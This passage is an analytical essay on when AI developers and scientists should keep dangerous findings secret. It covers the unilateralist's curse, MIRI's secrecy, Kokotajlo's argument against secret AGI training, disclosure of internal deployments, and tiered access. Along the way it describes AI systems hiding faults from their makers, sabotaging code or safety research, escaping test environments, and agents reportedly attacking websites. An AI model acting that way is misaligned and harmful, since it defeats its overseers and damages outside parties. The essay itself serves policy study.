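Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone for the common good should be less willing to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias. One way to follow it is a majority vote. Another is to let a single member decide, which they illustrate with the deliberately silly rule that the tallest person chooses. In the example above, even that rule would cut the chance of a mistaken release from 65 to 10 per cent, because only one group's error could lead to release.

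Groups that cannot communicate can still raise their own standards for publishing, by each asking what the finding would be worth if every other group had judged it too dangerous. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, where a typical error in estimating the net benefit is 1, two groups should each publish only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four groups only if it is above 1. To apply this rule, a laboratory would need to know roughly how many others hold the same finding, which may be hard to learn without revealing its own. Scientists who could identify one another have acted together. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

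The historical record does not clearly support the principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites the original paper's concession that universal conformity might not have made the past better. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with his clearance presumably thought he should not, so the principle seems to imply that he should have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. They also suggest that past scholars deferred too much to authority, so the curse partly corrected another bias. Modern science rewards originality and being first, and may no longer need that correction.

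The earlier, 2013 version of Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse* includes a worry more relevant to AI companies, that conformity helps already powerful groups coordinate. Society is better off, for example, if every boss in a criminal cartel is ready to break ranks. A pact among AI developers to keep quiet about their own conduct would deserve similar suspicion. Ellsberg's secret also concerned its keepers' conduct, since it was about what a government knew and hid about its own war. The principle of conformity is much easier to defend for the instructions for a weapon, because almost everyone, including the developers' critics, has an interest in keeping them secret.

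*The Progressive*, an American magazine, treated the two kinds of secret as one. In 1979 it published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which its staff had pieced together and which apparently only four governments had known. The staff argued that nuclear secrecy let a security elite make policy without proper public scrutiny, and that ending it was worth the help this would give countries seeking the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong. But it is not obvious that the public needed to know the mechanism to debate nuclear policy.

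### When discussing a danger spreads it

Even a discussion without technical details can prompt people to pursue a weapon by revealing that others fear it. Lewis and colleagues give two examples. Japan inferred from the public repudiation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols that Western powers thought such weapons useful, then developed and used its own in the Second World War. Al-Qaeda started a biological weapons programme after it noticed American concern about bioterrorism.

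Publicity can expose a specialist paper to a much wider audience. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, gives the example of scientists who assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. They published their methods, and the press then explained the implications to the public. Late attempts at secrecy can also backfire by drawing attention, as the ban on the book *Spycatcher* did. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public argument over whether a paper should have appeared may also reward researchers who want notoriety or citations.

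The mousepox case of 2001 shows why silence is hard to recommend as a general rule. Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations modified the mousepox virus and found that it killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone might do the same to smallpox. The Australian government judged publication safer, partly because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it showed that a vaccine alone might fail. Other scientists thought the information should have stayed secret.

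The bird flu research of 2011 led to a similar dispute. Two laboratories showed that the H5N1 virus, which has killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, could become transmissible between mammals. A board that advises the American government recommended against publishing the papers because they might help someone make a pandemic strain. Supporters of the research replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature among the "bad actors", since withholding the information would make natural H5N1 harder to monitor. This somewhat weakens the irreversibility argument, because a group that stays silent can publish later but cannot undo deaths from an outbreak that better monitoring would have caught.

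Lewis and colleagues advise deciding what to disclose before the experiment, when the hazardous result does not exist and there is no controversy to attract attention. They would choose the form of disclosure that most disadvantages plausible attackers. That might mean verifying who reads the details, or not drawing attention to a misuse that an expert could infer. An AI developer could likewise decide before a dangerous test what it would publish afterwards.

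### Secrecy by default at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend, went much further than withholding a small class of facts. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

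Some of MIRI's reasons for withholding research concerned hazards. MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would make powerful AI easier to understand and control, and Soares thought it hard to predict what else such concepts might make possible. He compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation but does nothing to speed it up, so publishing an idea like that would be safe. Probability theory can't sort photographs on its own, but it was central to the development of machine learning. If MIRI's ideas were like probability theory, publishing them might help others build powerful AI faster without making it safer.

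Other reasons concerned the pace of research. Soares reported that researchers had been shying away from ideas whose implications they had not yet examined, and that they thought more freely in closed retreats, where they knew their discussions would stay private. He added that writing up half-formed ideas took time and helped few readers. He also admitted substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from outsiders and more difficulty attracting researchers and donors. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios for *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the decision was useful, if only because it would generate data on the consequences.

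The consequences are hard to judge. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the non-public research Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Soares did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. He did not suggest that secrecy was the cause, but outsiders who might have helped him decide could not examine the work. The institute kept most of its other research private by default and warned that what it did publish was unrepresentative. It has since shifted its focus from research towards policy and public communication.

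Donors have found the results equally hard to judge. In the discussion under *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser*, a commenter asked for at least basic facts about any projects the institute considered too dangerous to describe, such as the hours spent, the type of project and whether it was still running. A MIRI employee replied that the comment overstated how much the institute had withheld for fear of speeding up AI, and that this fear was not why it published no full list of outputs and budgets. The exchange suggests that once an organisation becomes known for secrecy, outsiders can easily lose track of whether it has withheld something as hazardous or simply not reported it.

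### What strategists would still publish

The four-step argument does not support secret laws, secret risk limits or hidden incidents. Companies cannot follow a law they have not seen. Publishing a risk limit such as OpenAI's "critical" threshold gives an attacker almost no help, and if the limit were secret, the company could change it without outsiders knowing.

Incident reports need more care because they may describe both a failure and the method behind it. But the public can learn that a system broke out of its test environment, what damage it did and how long its operators took to notice, without learning how to repeat the escape. Details of an open flaw can be withheld until it is fixed.

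Rivals and attackers can still learn something from the bare announcement that a model has crossed a published limit, as they could with Astra. Strategists who want public limits have to accept some of this risk, since a limit does little good if nobody can tell when a developer has crossed it. Their position amounts to publicly justified secrecy, in which a society openly debates and adopts rules for secrecy and then keeps certain facts secret under them. MIRI was open about its policy in this way, publishing the rule, arguing for it and listing its drawbacks.

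### Claims that outsiders cannot check

When critics bear the burden of proving that a secret is safe to publish, they usually need to know the secret. The 2013 version of "The Unilateralist's Curse" notes this problem with letting outsiders vote on publication, since telling them the secret would amount to publishing it. Insiders could imagine how the public would vote if it knew, but the result would still depend on the insiders' judgment.

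Insiders also have motives to exaggerate the danger of publishing. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued in an essay on secrecy and national security that access to deeper secrets brings status and is the main source of power for many insiders, so they come to see publication as a threat to the nation. Kantrowitz thought that a country would be militarily stronger in peacetime if it chose openness, even if its rivals did not. An AI company also looks more impressive if it calls its work too dangerous to publish than if it admits the work is unfinished or embarrassing.

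A dispute over botulinum toxin shows how such a claim can go wrong even when the people making it seem to be acting responsibly. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of the toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked to publish without depositing the genetic sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was available. This kept the sequence from attackers but also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. The hazard was much smaller than claimed, and the secrecy had helped to hide this. In the earlier calculation, delay is useful only if it allows someone to learn whether the danger is real.

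Defenders of withholding can reply that an institution can keep a fact secret while being open about its reasons for doing so. It can publish its criteria in advance, and someone outside the organisation can then check each withheld item against them. Lewis and colleagues' advice suggests several possible criteria, such as how much the information adds to what is widely available, who could use it and whether new technology will make it more or less dangerous. Scientific journals took a similar approach after two studies in the early 2000s raised fears about biological weapons. A group of them agreed to screen papers for information especially open to misuse and to seek external advice on whether to publish it. It may even be possible to check some things without seeing them. For companies that make DNA to order, Esvelt proposes encrypted screening that would compare orders with a list of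 hazardous sequences while keeping both confidential, and third parties could verify that the system was working properly.

The botulinum case supports this reply, since the original claim collapsed once independent laboratories could examine the evidence, which they did without needing to publish a weapon. It also suggests that review has to be demanding, because a committee that had read only the original researchers' account would probably have agreed with them. Reviewers need the underlying material and enough skill to test it. Some of them should come from outside the circle that made the claim, or they will tend to make the same errors they are supposed to catch. They also need the power to order publication, because a company can ignore their advice as easily as it can ignore a citizens' assembly.

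The risk of leaks gives strategists a reason to keep the number of reviewers small. A harder problem is that reviewers can examine only what someone submits. An organisation that keeps a project's existence secret never has to claim that anything about it is hazardous, so the public criteria never apply.

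## The case that secret AI development is itself the danger

Some of the people who most fear an AI catastrophe think a secret project is one of its most likely causes. A prominent example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported his view that OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very capable AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

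In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 piece from the AI Futures Project, he argued more broadly against secrecy. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that someone will train one before the decade ends.

### From secrecy to loss of control

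Kokotajlo guesses that developers typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to stay silent for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and enemies who might shut them down. Meanwhile, they would use the system to automate their own research and build more powerful successors. Automated research needs fewer people, which makes a secret easier to keep.

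A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the newest systems were trustworthy. They would report to an equally small group of executives and selected officials in the US executive branch. Kokotajlo expects the company to bring in the White House for its own protection. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who already shared the secret would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them could leak the secret. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere and did calculations before concluding that it was safe. He expects the arguments about AGI to be equally grave but to involve less calculation and more speculation.

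The risk of losing control of an AI system comes from faults that the system might hide. Engineers can find and repair many faults because the system does nothing to conceal them, but a system with the wrong goals might try to stop its makers from noticing. One such fault could be catastrophic if the system were more capable than its makers and had wide access to their computers. Kokotajlo expects hurried development to produce at least a few of these faults, and he thinks the most likely outcome is that the people in charge trust a system they should not. A footnote gives rough probabilities for different kinds of failure, but they add up to 95 per cent and their numbering does not match his list, so they are better read as a sign of his pessimism than as estimates.

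Kokotajlo claims that openness would bring between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. More reviewers would help if they noticed different things. If each reviewer independently had a 1 per cent chance of spotting a hidden fault, 30 reviewers would all miss it about 74 per cent of the time, while 300 would all miss it about 5 per cent of the time. In practice, reviewers who read the same documents would tend to miss the same things, so the gain would be smaller unless they could also test the model.

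Secrecy would also concentrate power, even if the systems did exactly what their operators wanted. The same few people could instruct an AI more capable than any human to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo hopes they would share their power, but thinks even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse it. For example, they might ask the AI how to avoid a trial over reckless decisions they had made earlier.

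### What Kokotajlo would disclose

Kokotajlo wants chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret, and he wants voluntary commitments and regulation to make that promise hard to break. Once a company's models reached certain benchmark scores, the company would publish its best internal results on all the important measures of capability. At least 10,000 outside researchers would have monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. The company would also publish and keep updating a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public. Anyone could comment on the safety case, and employees could criticize it online without clearing their posts first.

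Kokotajlo would still keep model weights away from terrorists, so his position is compatible with withholding instructions for a weapon. He disagrees with safety strategists who favour more secrecy mainly about whether the public should know what a company's best systems can do. He also concedes that the same small group would keep making the decisions, so his plan would let outsiders see far more than it would let them influence.

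### Whether announcements speed up rivals

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make matters worse, because announcing a milestone would lead rivals to race harder and the winner might be whoever cut the most corners on safety. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public does not. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, and he writes that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did.

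The comparison is less useful for understanding competition among American companies, as a critic pointed out in the online discussion of the essay. The critic did not expect them to spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union had spied on the bomb project. Published results, research access and employees' accounts could point competitors towards the right research and help them raise money. Competitors could also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It seemed to the critic that the disagreement depended mainly on how much the disclosures would speed up rivals, but neither side estimated the effect.

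A defender of the proposal replied that these were good reasons for a company not to act alone, but that a rule for every company should be judged by its effect on the whole industry. The defender argued that narrowing the leading company's advantage would do little harm unless companies spend more on safety when their American rivals are further behind. The defender added that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is going on, whereas everyone else can dismiss the rumours as hype. The critic partly agreed, but still put the chance that public pressure would reduce safety spending at 2 to 20 per cent.

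The objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Access for 10,000 researchers gives competitors the most opportunities to copy a model, though monitoring and limits on each researcher's use would reduce them. A safety case helps competitors much less, since an argument about why a system is under control does not include instructions for building it. Test results fall in between, because a jump in a published score could be an idea hazard, as the announcement about Astra was.

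### Models the public never uses

Companies already do some of what Kokotajlo fears, on a smaller scale, when they use a model internally before releasing it or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment, and much of the literature limits the term to models that only the developer can use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) count any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, writing the code that trains new models, or testing them, even if customers can use it too. This broader definition makes sense for oversight, because a model that can alter its successor's training is a concern whether or not the public can use it.

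Outsiders cannot see this work because companies are not obliged to release their models. An internal model may lack both the thousands of users who can report a released model's odd behaviour and the outside testers who often examine a model before launch. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "widely used internally" during the later stages of its development. Charnock and colleagues cite a 24-hour period that Anthropic set aside to test it for misaligned behaviour before that wide use began. A model with the wrong goals could insert weaknesses into code, manipulate safety research or corrupt the data used to train the next model.

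Internal use can also harm people outside the company. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the July attack on Hugging Face was one of at least 80 incidents involving its AI agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations.

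In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited researchers' findings suggesting that OpenAI knew by June that its agents had hijacked a German website, and asked why the company had not disclosed this. If the researchers were right, earlier disclosure might have alerted people before the July attack.

### Fifteen questions for developers

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions for developers to answer about their internal models, in four groups.

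| Subject | What developers would disclose | Risks of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to released ones; their scores on tests relevant to automating AI research; the share of the computing used to run models that goes to internal ones; where their abilities differ from those of public models | Competitors learn about research plans or a coming model; news of a shift towards internal use prompts them to speed up; frequent testing is costly |
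| Use | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how | Competitors learn about working methods or new uses; regulators and the public object to how little supervision there is |
| Safeguards | Which measures are in place; how the company has tried to defeat them; how the models score on tests of misaligned behaviour and of how easily people can monitor them | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to evade the measures; weak safeguards embarrass the company |
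| Governance | Which uses are forbidden; what rules and reporting channels apply to staff; which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond; how it reviews its practices; who has access | Poor practices embarrass the company; it avoids looking for problems it would have to report; it excuses its own failings by pointing to weaker rivals |

Public summaries would leave out sensitive details, which regulators and trusted evaluators could see. Companies would report whenever their internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. The paper prioritises four questions: which worrying behaviours a company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards it has, and what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The last question is a good choice because a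 company can count the reviewed changes, and a falling percentage would itself be a warning.

The paper argues from earlier research and from what companies already publish. It reports no experiment showing that these disclosures would make internal use safer, and it does not estimate the burdens they would impose. Its best practical evidence concerns outside access to company systems. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses, which he could not have found by reading a report.

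Charnock and colleagues concede that reports are hard to verify and that a developer could understate its risks. They think developers have little incentive to do this, because others could later use the written record to challenge them. That seems optimistic, since their own list of risks shows how much a developer might want to hide, and a false report endangers the developer only if someone discovers that it is false.

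Some researchers would nevertheless rather have such reports than fixed limits. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Five clearly preferred transparency to "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response by developers or governments. One wanted "mandatory reporting and monitoring" so that people could make informed decisions as the technology developed. Those who preferred transparency argued that a precise limit, such as a test score, may not track the danger it is meant to represent, and that a limit set too early could block useful work.

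Five people is a small group, and the sample was not random. The researchers invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. According to the abstract, almost all of them favoured transparency measures, which is compatible with also wanting limits. The abstract also gives 17 of the 25 as expecting companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced research systems for themselves, but the body of the paper puts the figure at half of the 20 who gave a clear answer. Reporting does not remove the need for limits. Kokotajlo's own plan uses benchmark scores to decide when publication must begin, and a report of a dangerous result has little effect if nobody has agreed what should happen next.

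### Employees as a source of information

When outsiders cannot check a company's report, its employees may be the only people able to contradict it. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff whose jobs cover the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. If a worker can show that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

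This protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, the worker's superiors, or colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to journalists or outside research groups. In Kokotajlo's scenario, where the White House takes part in the secrecy, a report to a federal authority might achieve little, which makes the state's attorney general more important.

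### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), TechCrunch reported on 8 October that the three had published a letter denying that they mishandled sensitive information and warning that their dismissal was discouraging safety work inside the company.

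The case began with a press leak on 1 September, when The Information, a technology news site, claimed that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and OpenAI's researchers had read these to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni and Korbak had been arguing for designs that would keep such reasoning visible. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some had set their chats with an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, to disappear on the messaging app Signal. Balesni says the investigators suspected Greenblatt of being the source of the leak. Greenblatt, who had helped METR with its investigation, denies being the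 source.

In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach went "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns, agrees that people must be able to monitor frontier models, and says it generally keeps employment matters private. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason it dismissed them.

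The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied, "talking to METR was my job". In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. He told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he sent. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she reported it when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, which leaves the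 reason for her dismissal unclear.

Nobody outside the company can settle this on the published evidence. Disappearing messages remove the record that might have shown a leak or cleared the people accused of one. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but they are a poor choice for someone who handles secrets at work and may later have to account for it. The three themselves say, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, that nearly 400 other employees signed a July petition for an industry-wide slowdown. This counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour because it makes it less likely that the three were fired for speaking out alone, though few of the signatories can have worked so closely with outside investigators.

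OpenAI's history makes its critics less willing to take its word. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the commentator thezvi discusses a letter that asks for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. He argues that OpenAI would have endorsed the letter's recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them, and suggests watching whether it adopts such rules.

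Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, employees who don't know which rule the three broke have reason to avoid outside investigators. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to them. The rule is clearer under Anthropic's October agreement to give METR staff access like an employee's. Employees should share information unless it falls into certain categories. One of those categories is the architecture, or internal design, of Anthropic's models, which the company considers especially likely to leak. But architecture can determine whether people can read a model's reasoning, which is what worried Balesni and Korbak. A company could disclose that a new model writes down less of its reasoning without explaining the design responsible.

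## The case for giving different audiences different levels of detail

A developer that discloses a change in a model's visible reasoning but keeps the model's design private is using a simple form of tiered access. Supporters of tiered access want developers to divide findings this way routinely, under published rules, with separate versions for the public, vetted researchers, regulators and rival developers.

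Kwon (2025), in *Democracy in the Dark*, compares giving each audience a different level of detail to financial reporting, where companies file detailed documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission and also give ordinary investors a readable summary. Kwon, an analyst at the Center for AI Policy, would have AI developers write in-depth reports for technical experts, plain explanations for lawmakers and the public, and structured reports for government agencies. He thinks this reporting would help national security, because a government that responds to an arms race with secrecy may not know how or where companies are using advanced systems. Developers of more dangerous systems would also have greater duties. A start-up with a help-desk chatbot might publish a short description of its model, while the developer of a model that could aid a biological attack would face audits.

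The comparison fails in one important respect because a citizen who distrusts the summary of a biological test cannot read the full report, as an investor can with a public filing. Tiered access therefore needs a substitute for reading the full report.

### One test result and its readers

Suppose that a developer tests whether an unreleased model could help a novice plan laboratory work relevant to a dangerous pathogen. Of sixty volunteers without scientific training, half use the model and half have only the internet. Biologists mark the plans. The volunteers with the model average 46 per cent and the others 28 per cent. The developer had announced beforehand that a gap of more than 15 points would trigger stricter safeguards, so it adds them and then releases the model.

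| Audience | What it would receive | What it would use this for |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The kind of test, the number of volunteers, both scores and their margin of error, the 15-point limit, the safeguards in general terms, and a note of what the developer left out and why | Judging whether the developer kept to its own limit, and whether the limit was strict enough |
| Vetted researchers | The marking scheme, each volunteer's scores without names, supervised use of the model, and transcripts without the most dangerous passages | Finding mistakes in the test and repeating it |
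| The regulator | The full report, with complete transcripts, the results of attempts to defeat the safeguards, and the text behind every redaction | Deciding whether the developer obeyed the law and whether its redactions were justified |
| Other developers | A confidential warning that models of this ability can help novices with this kind of work, and an account of which safeguards held up | Testing and protecting their own models before release |

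The public version includes everything a citizen would need to argue that the limit should have been 10 points, or that the developer should not have released the model at all. It does reveal that a model can help a novice. That is an idea hazard, and redaction could not remove it without hiding the result.

Other developers are the most awkward audience because they have both the most urgent use for a warning and the most to gain from a clue about how a competitor's model reached a dangerous level. Their own models may soon reach the same level. A shared system of labels might let developers tell one another about problems without describing them in public. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a numbered identifier for each known safety hazard in an AI system, modelled on the numbers that the CVE list gives to software flaws. A developer could then state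 in its system card, the report it publishes on a model, that it had fixed a particular hazard. This would work better for a hole in a filter than for the finding in the example, because a model's knowledge of biology is not a flaw that a company can patch.

Dividing a finding in this way can also be difficult. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) calls this the bundling problem. In its example, someone who shows a driver's licence to prove their age also reveals everything else on the card, but if they cut out the date of birth and showed only that, nobody would believe it. The transcripts in the biological test have the same problem, because they are the best evidence that the model helped the volunteers but also contain the help it gave them.

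### Structured transparency

Trask and colleagues use the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that enforce preset rules about who should know what, when, and what they may do with it. For example, a secret ballot produces a public total without revealing anyone's vote, and a bomb-sniffing dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. The paper divides the task into five parts, which it explains using the example of a letter. All five would matter in the biological test.

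Input privacy lets people process information they cannot see, as a postal service does when it carries a sealed envelope. For example, an outside laboratory could test a model with its own questions inside a secure computing environment. The developer would not see the questions, so it could not train a later model on them, and the laboratory would not get the model's weights.

Output privacy stops the recipient of a result from working out the material behind it. Suppose the biologists marked ten equally weighted stages of the plan, and the developer published the average of 46 per cent along with the scores for nine stages that it considered harmless. If those nine scores added up to 370, anyone could subtract them from the total of 460 and find that the volunteers scored 90 per cent on the missing stage, where the model was most useful. To prevent this, the developer would have to publish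 fewer figures or blur them. Differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much a reader can infer about any one entry in a dataset, could protect an individual volunteer's results, but it would be of limited help here because the hazard is a pattern across all the volunteers.

Input verification shows where information came from, as a signature does on a letter. A regulator would want to know that the transcripts came from the model the developer was about to release, not a weaker version. If the developer published a digital fingerprint of the transcripts on the day of the test, as Anthropic did with the software flaws it had not yet disclosed, the regulator could later confirm that nobody had altered them. The fingerprint would not show that the developer had included every transcript.

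Output verification shows that the processing was done properly, and Trask and colleagues compare it to the wax seal on a letter. In the test, it would mean confirming that 46 per cent is the average of the marks and that the developer did not drop the volunteers who did best. Trask and colleagues argue that an auditor could combine this with input privacy to check such a calculation without reading the transcripts, learning only the answers to agreed questions. But a correct average does not show whether the biologists marked sensibly or whether a good plan on paper predicts success in a laboratory, so someone qualified has to read the plans to judge that.

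The fifth part, flow governance, concerns who can change the arrangement, which the paper illustrates with a safe that only the intended recipient can open. The transcripts would be better kept in a box with several keys, one each for the developer, the regulator and a public-interest group. If all three had to agree to open it, the developer could keep the regulator out. If any two were enough, the regulator and the group could open the box over the developer's objection, and the developer acting alone could not publish the contents or show them to a friendly reviewer. The number of keys required is a political choice, although software can enforce it.

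Trask and colleagues acknowledge that these techniques have limits. Nothing can fully solve what they call the copy problem, that people who have received information can pass it on. In 2020 they thought the field still lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use, and some methods needed heavy computation even for simple tasks. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the approach to AI governance and claims that "small actors can audit information to which they do not themselves have access". This would help a charity or a small country a great deal, but only with questions that a computation can answer.

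Trask and colleagues also warn that the tools are morally neutral and will enforce any flow of information their designers consider ideal, and they ask, "ideal for whom?" A company could build a system that worked flawlessly but sent the regulator only flattering averages. Whoever sets the rules therefore needs some authority to do so.

### Secrets under a public rule

The political theorist Dennis Thompson's 1999 article "Democratic Secrecy" starts from the problem that citizens sometimes cannot evaluate a policy "because the act of evaluating defeats the policy" (quoted in Chinen 2009, *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*). For example, police checkpoints for drunk drivers would be useless if the police published the times and places. Yet a police chief can explain in public that the department runs checkpoints and will conceal where they are, and citizens can object to the practice without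 knowing about any particular checkpoint.

Thompson turned this into a general condition that secrecy about a policy "requires second-order publicity", meaning publicity about the decision to keep it secret. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno 2017), a dissertation that Thompson supervised, quotes this condition with approval. Under it, officials may keep a fact secret if they make public the rule that allows the secrecy, so that people can debate the rule and change it. The American Constitution, for example, requires each house of Congress to publish a journal of its proceedings, except for the parts that the house judges to require secrecy.

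*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) argues that in a democracy, agreement to a rule can justify secrets that the people who agreed to it have never seen. A speed limit binds drivers who think it is too low and drivers who have never thought about it, because its authority comes from the process that produced it. Citizens likewise authorise officials to make decisions within certain limits, and they need not know every decision for that power to be legitimate. The argument holds only if officials stay within those limits and can be held to account.

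The argument is about governments, and applying it to AI companies requires an extra step because the public doesn't elect their directors. Anthropic publishes its grounds for redacting risk reports, and MIRI published its reasons for keeping research private, so both met Thompson's demand for publicity. But the organisations adopted those rules themselves, without the public's involvement. For a company's secret to be fully publicly justified, a legislature or some other public body would have to adopt the rule, or at least have the power to overrule it.

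Thompson's condition rules out what scholars call deep secrets, whose existence is hidden from the public, but allows shallow ones, where people know that a secret exists but not what it contains. The developer in the example could withhold its transcripts, but it could not conceal that it had run the test or that the model had passed the 15-point limit. A project known only to a few executives and officials, such as the one Kokotajlo fears, would fail the condition. So would secret criteria for deciding which models are too dangerous to release, and the White House's confidential framework for reviewing models is open to the same objection.

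The condition also means that necessity alone does not justify secrecy. Poland's government refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons on its territory, and its leaders saw the American alliance as protection against Russia. A 2026 essay on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association grants that secrecy may sometimes be necessary and asks whether this is enough to make it a legitimate exercise of democratic authority. On Thompson's view, it is not. A developer may be right that publishing a fact would be dangerous, but without a rule that others can contest, the public has only the developer's word.

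Bruno adds that secrecy should be limited in breadth and should eventually end. An agency may hide its operational details but not its basic mission or general methods, and the need for openness grows when it uses morally risky methods such as deception. Governments often set a date for publication, commonly after 25 or 30 years, and Poland reviews its classified documents every five years. Decades would be far too long for most AI secrets. The scores in the example would be harmless once many models could match them, perhaps within a year or two. The dangerous passages in the transcripts might never be safe to publish, and Bruno makes a similar exception for technical documents about nuclear weapons.

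### What the laws require

In September 2024, after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three academic leaders for advice on how the state should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from that request, appeared on 17 June 2025 and based its principles on "trust but verify". It found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, listing the data developers acquire, their safety and security practices, their testing before release and the later effects of their models. Companies usually present security as a reason to disclose less, but the report includes it among the things the public knows too little about.

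Bommasani and colleagues argue that transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. They treat publication by companies as a first step, after which outsiders should be able to check the claims. They propose legal protection for independent evaluators and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release. They take no position on any particular bill.

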